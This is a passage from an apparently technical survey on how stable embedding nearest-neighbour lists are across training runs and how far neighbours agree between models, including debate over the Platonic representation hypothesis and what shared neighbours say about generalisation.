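Retraining can change a neighbour list even when the data and settings stay the same, a problem that first attracted attention with word vectors. In *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018) measured how many of a word's ten nearest neighbours two sets of vectors share. Even fairly common words, with 100 to 200 occurrences, were often unstable.

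Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, drew new collections of documents from an original collection, with repeats allowed, and trained embeddings on each. Including or leaving out particular documents could change the similarities between words substantially, especially in small collections. They recommended averaging over several resampled collections rather than relying on a single trained model.

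Newer kinds of embedding have the same problem. In *Link Prediction or Perdition*, Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026) studied knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples such as "France, has capital, Paris". They trained seven types of model to predict missing facts, using five random seeds. Runs with similar overall accuracy often made different predictions and gave the same entity very different neighbours. The researchers also varied one source of randomness at a time, such as the initial weights or the order of the training examples. Each source alone caused about as much instability as all of them together, so fixing only the initial weights would not solve the problem.

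Méroué and colleagues found that more accurate settings were not necessarily more stable. Schumacher, Reichelt and Strohmaier (2026), in *The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings*, trained more than 150,000 embeddings of networks such as citation graphs, with 4 to 4,096 dimensions. Two of the five methods generally became more stable with more dimensions, while two others often became less stable or followed no steady trend. The number of dimensions that gave the most stable embeddings did not always give the best predictions.

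More training data doesn't always make two networks' nearest neighbours match. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, trained pairs of simple linear networks to reproduce their input. Under plain gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs at any finite sample size met the researchers' standard for matching neighbours, because each run kept traces of its initial weights. With weight decay, the neighbours matched reliably from 4,096 examples onwards. Neighbours in image classifiers matched better than the researchers had predicted. With 250,000 training images, they matched closely enough in all 96 pairs of runs, even without weight decay.

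Researchers who report stability should state whether they compared runs in pairs or all at once, because the two methods can give different results. Suppose five runs start from the same list of ten neighbours, and each replaces a different neighbour with one that appears in no other run. Any two runs then share eight neighbours, an overlap of 0.8, but only five neighbours appear in all five lists. Reporting the effects of new seeds and resampled documents separately is also useful, since a list that stays the same across seeds may still depend on a few documents.

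### Shared neighbours and the Platonic representation hypothesis

The same comparison works for models that share only the items they process. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) used it in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* to argue that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. For each of 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, they found the ten nearest pictures in a vision model's embeddings and the ten nearest captions in a language model's. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average overlap between the two lists.

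Better language models shared more nearest neighbours with vision models, which is the main evidence that text and image representations converge. The highest score was 0.16, an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. This is about 16 times the overlap expected by chance, but most neighbours still differ, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether this counts as strong agreement.

Huh and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect convergence. In a world of separate events, each with exactly one picture and one caption, two pictures occur together exactly as often as their captions do, so both pairs have the same pointwise mutual information. Certain models, like word2vec with negative sampling, end up with dot products equal to this quantity plus a constant. A picture model and a text model of this kind would therefore rank the same events as similar. The argument depends on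 the exact one-to-one match, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real pictures and captions can each contain information the other lacks.

### What happens when the pool grows

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that 1,024 pictures are too few to test whether models agree in detail. In such a small pool, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. With more pictures of cars, a vision model can find one in the same pose, while a language model can find a caption about the same make.

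When the pool grew from 1,024 items to 15 million and the queries stayed the same, the overlap at k = 10 between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still about 12,000 times chance, but fewer than one neighbour in a hundred is shared. Pairs of models that process the same kind of data kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62, so a larger pool doesn't eliminate agreement by itself. Agreement between text and images also stayed stable when k grew with the pool to cover the nearest 1%.

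Shi and colleagues attribute the drop at least partly to a change of scale, since the ten nearest neighbours in a larger pool lie closer to the query. They repeated the test with pools of 256 to 16,384 photographs. Each doubling of the pool cut the overlap by about a third for the typical pair of a vision and a language model, by about 14% for two vision models, and by under 1% for language models that differed only in their random seed. Chance overlap halves with each doubling. A mutual nearest-neighbour score therefore means little without k and the pool size.

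The trend with model strength is also less secure. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the original 1,024 pairs. When they measured strength by tests of reasoning and knowledge, newer models showed less agreement than the earlier trend predicted. The trend partly continued when they measured strength by text prediction and common sense. They also note that a picture usually has many valid captions. Adding several captions per picture, or several pictures per caption, lowered the score even when they counted any match from the right source as correct.

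### Agreement on neighbours without agreement on distances

Two models can give an item the same nearest neighbours but differ in how similar those neighbours are to it. Gröger and colleagues found signs of this in the Wikipedia data after correcting the scores for chance and for the search over layers. The correlation between language ability and mutual nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The correlation between language ability and centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities of all pairs of items at once, fell from 0.86 to 0.45. They concluded that models converge on local neighbourhoods but not on the overall geometry.

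You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison changes two things at once, because CKA covers the whole space and also depends on exact similarities. For each model, they connected all items with a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length, and then counted the links that two models shared. This overlap also tended to rise with model strength, but the rise flattened when shared links had to have similar lengths. They therefore see convergence in which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less in the distances between them.

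Shi and colleagues cast doubt on both conclusions. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared. The tree therefore mostly repeats the overlap at k = 1. They also found that correcting for the search over layers can reverse a trend. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correction changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, largely because the chance level grew with model size. At fixed layers, the corrected trend kept its sign. That family provided only three sizes, but the result leaves open whether distances converge.

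Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose a reason why models would agree more on neighbours than on distances. They assume that each item has a few attributes and that its vector is a weighted sum of nearly orthogonal attribute directions plus noise. As in the additive model of identity, role and context, the cosine of two items then depends mainly on the weights of the attributes they share. Another model may use different weights and so produce different cosines, but items that share many attributes will still tend to be close.

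In their experiments, centring and normalising the vectors consistently raised agreement between models. Agreement was also higher for common words than for rare ones, which fits the idea that models learn rare words from too few examples.

### Why shared neighbours do not mean shared generalisation

If two features always occur together in a test pool, matching neighbours can't show that two models encode the same one. Suppose every photograph in the pool shows either a cow on grass or a camel on sand, and one model encodes the animal while the other encodes the background. Both place cow photographs near other cow photographs, so their neighbours can match perfectly. But given a new photograph of a cow on a beach, the first model places it among the cows and the second places it among the camels.

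Models with identical vectors can generalise differently if their later layers use different directions in the embedding space. An earlier section also showed that models with different vectors can produce equal outputs.

Neighbour agreement can still predict performance on a task that depends on it. In *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) took paired texts, such as a sentence and its translation, and measured how far the two texts' neighbours overlap within each of 25 text-embedding models. Across the models, this overlap had a rank correlation of up to 0.97 with the score for matching translations. Finding a translation is itself a nearest-neighbour task, which makes the high correlation less surprising. On RTE3, which pairs statements with their contradictions, the correlation was −0.23 for English and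 no higher than 0.49 in any language. These estimates are rough because the set has only 90 pairs, but they give no reason to expect the relationship to hold for every task.

To find out whether two models generalise alike, one has to compare their answers item by item on new data, preferably data in which properties that used to occur together no longer do. Models with similar accuracy may fail on different items. If each gets 80% right and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 64% of the items and both wrong on 4%, so they will succeed or fail together on 68%. If they do so on 90%, Cohen's kappa is 0.69, which is good evidence that the same items are difficult for both. Comparing their wrong answers then shows whether they also make the same mistakes.
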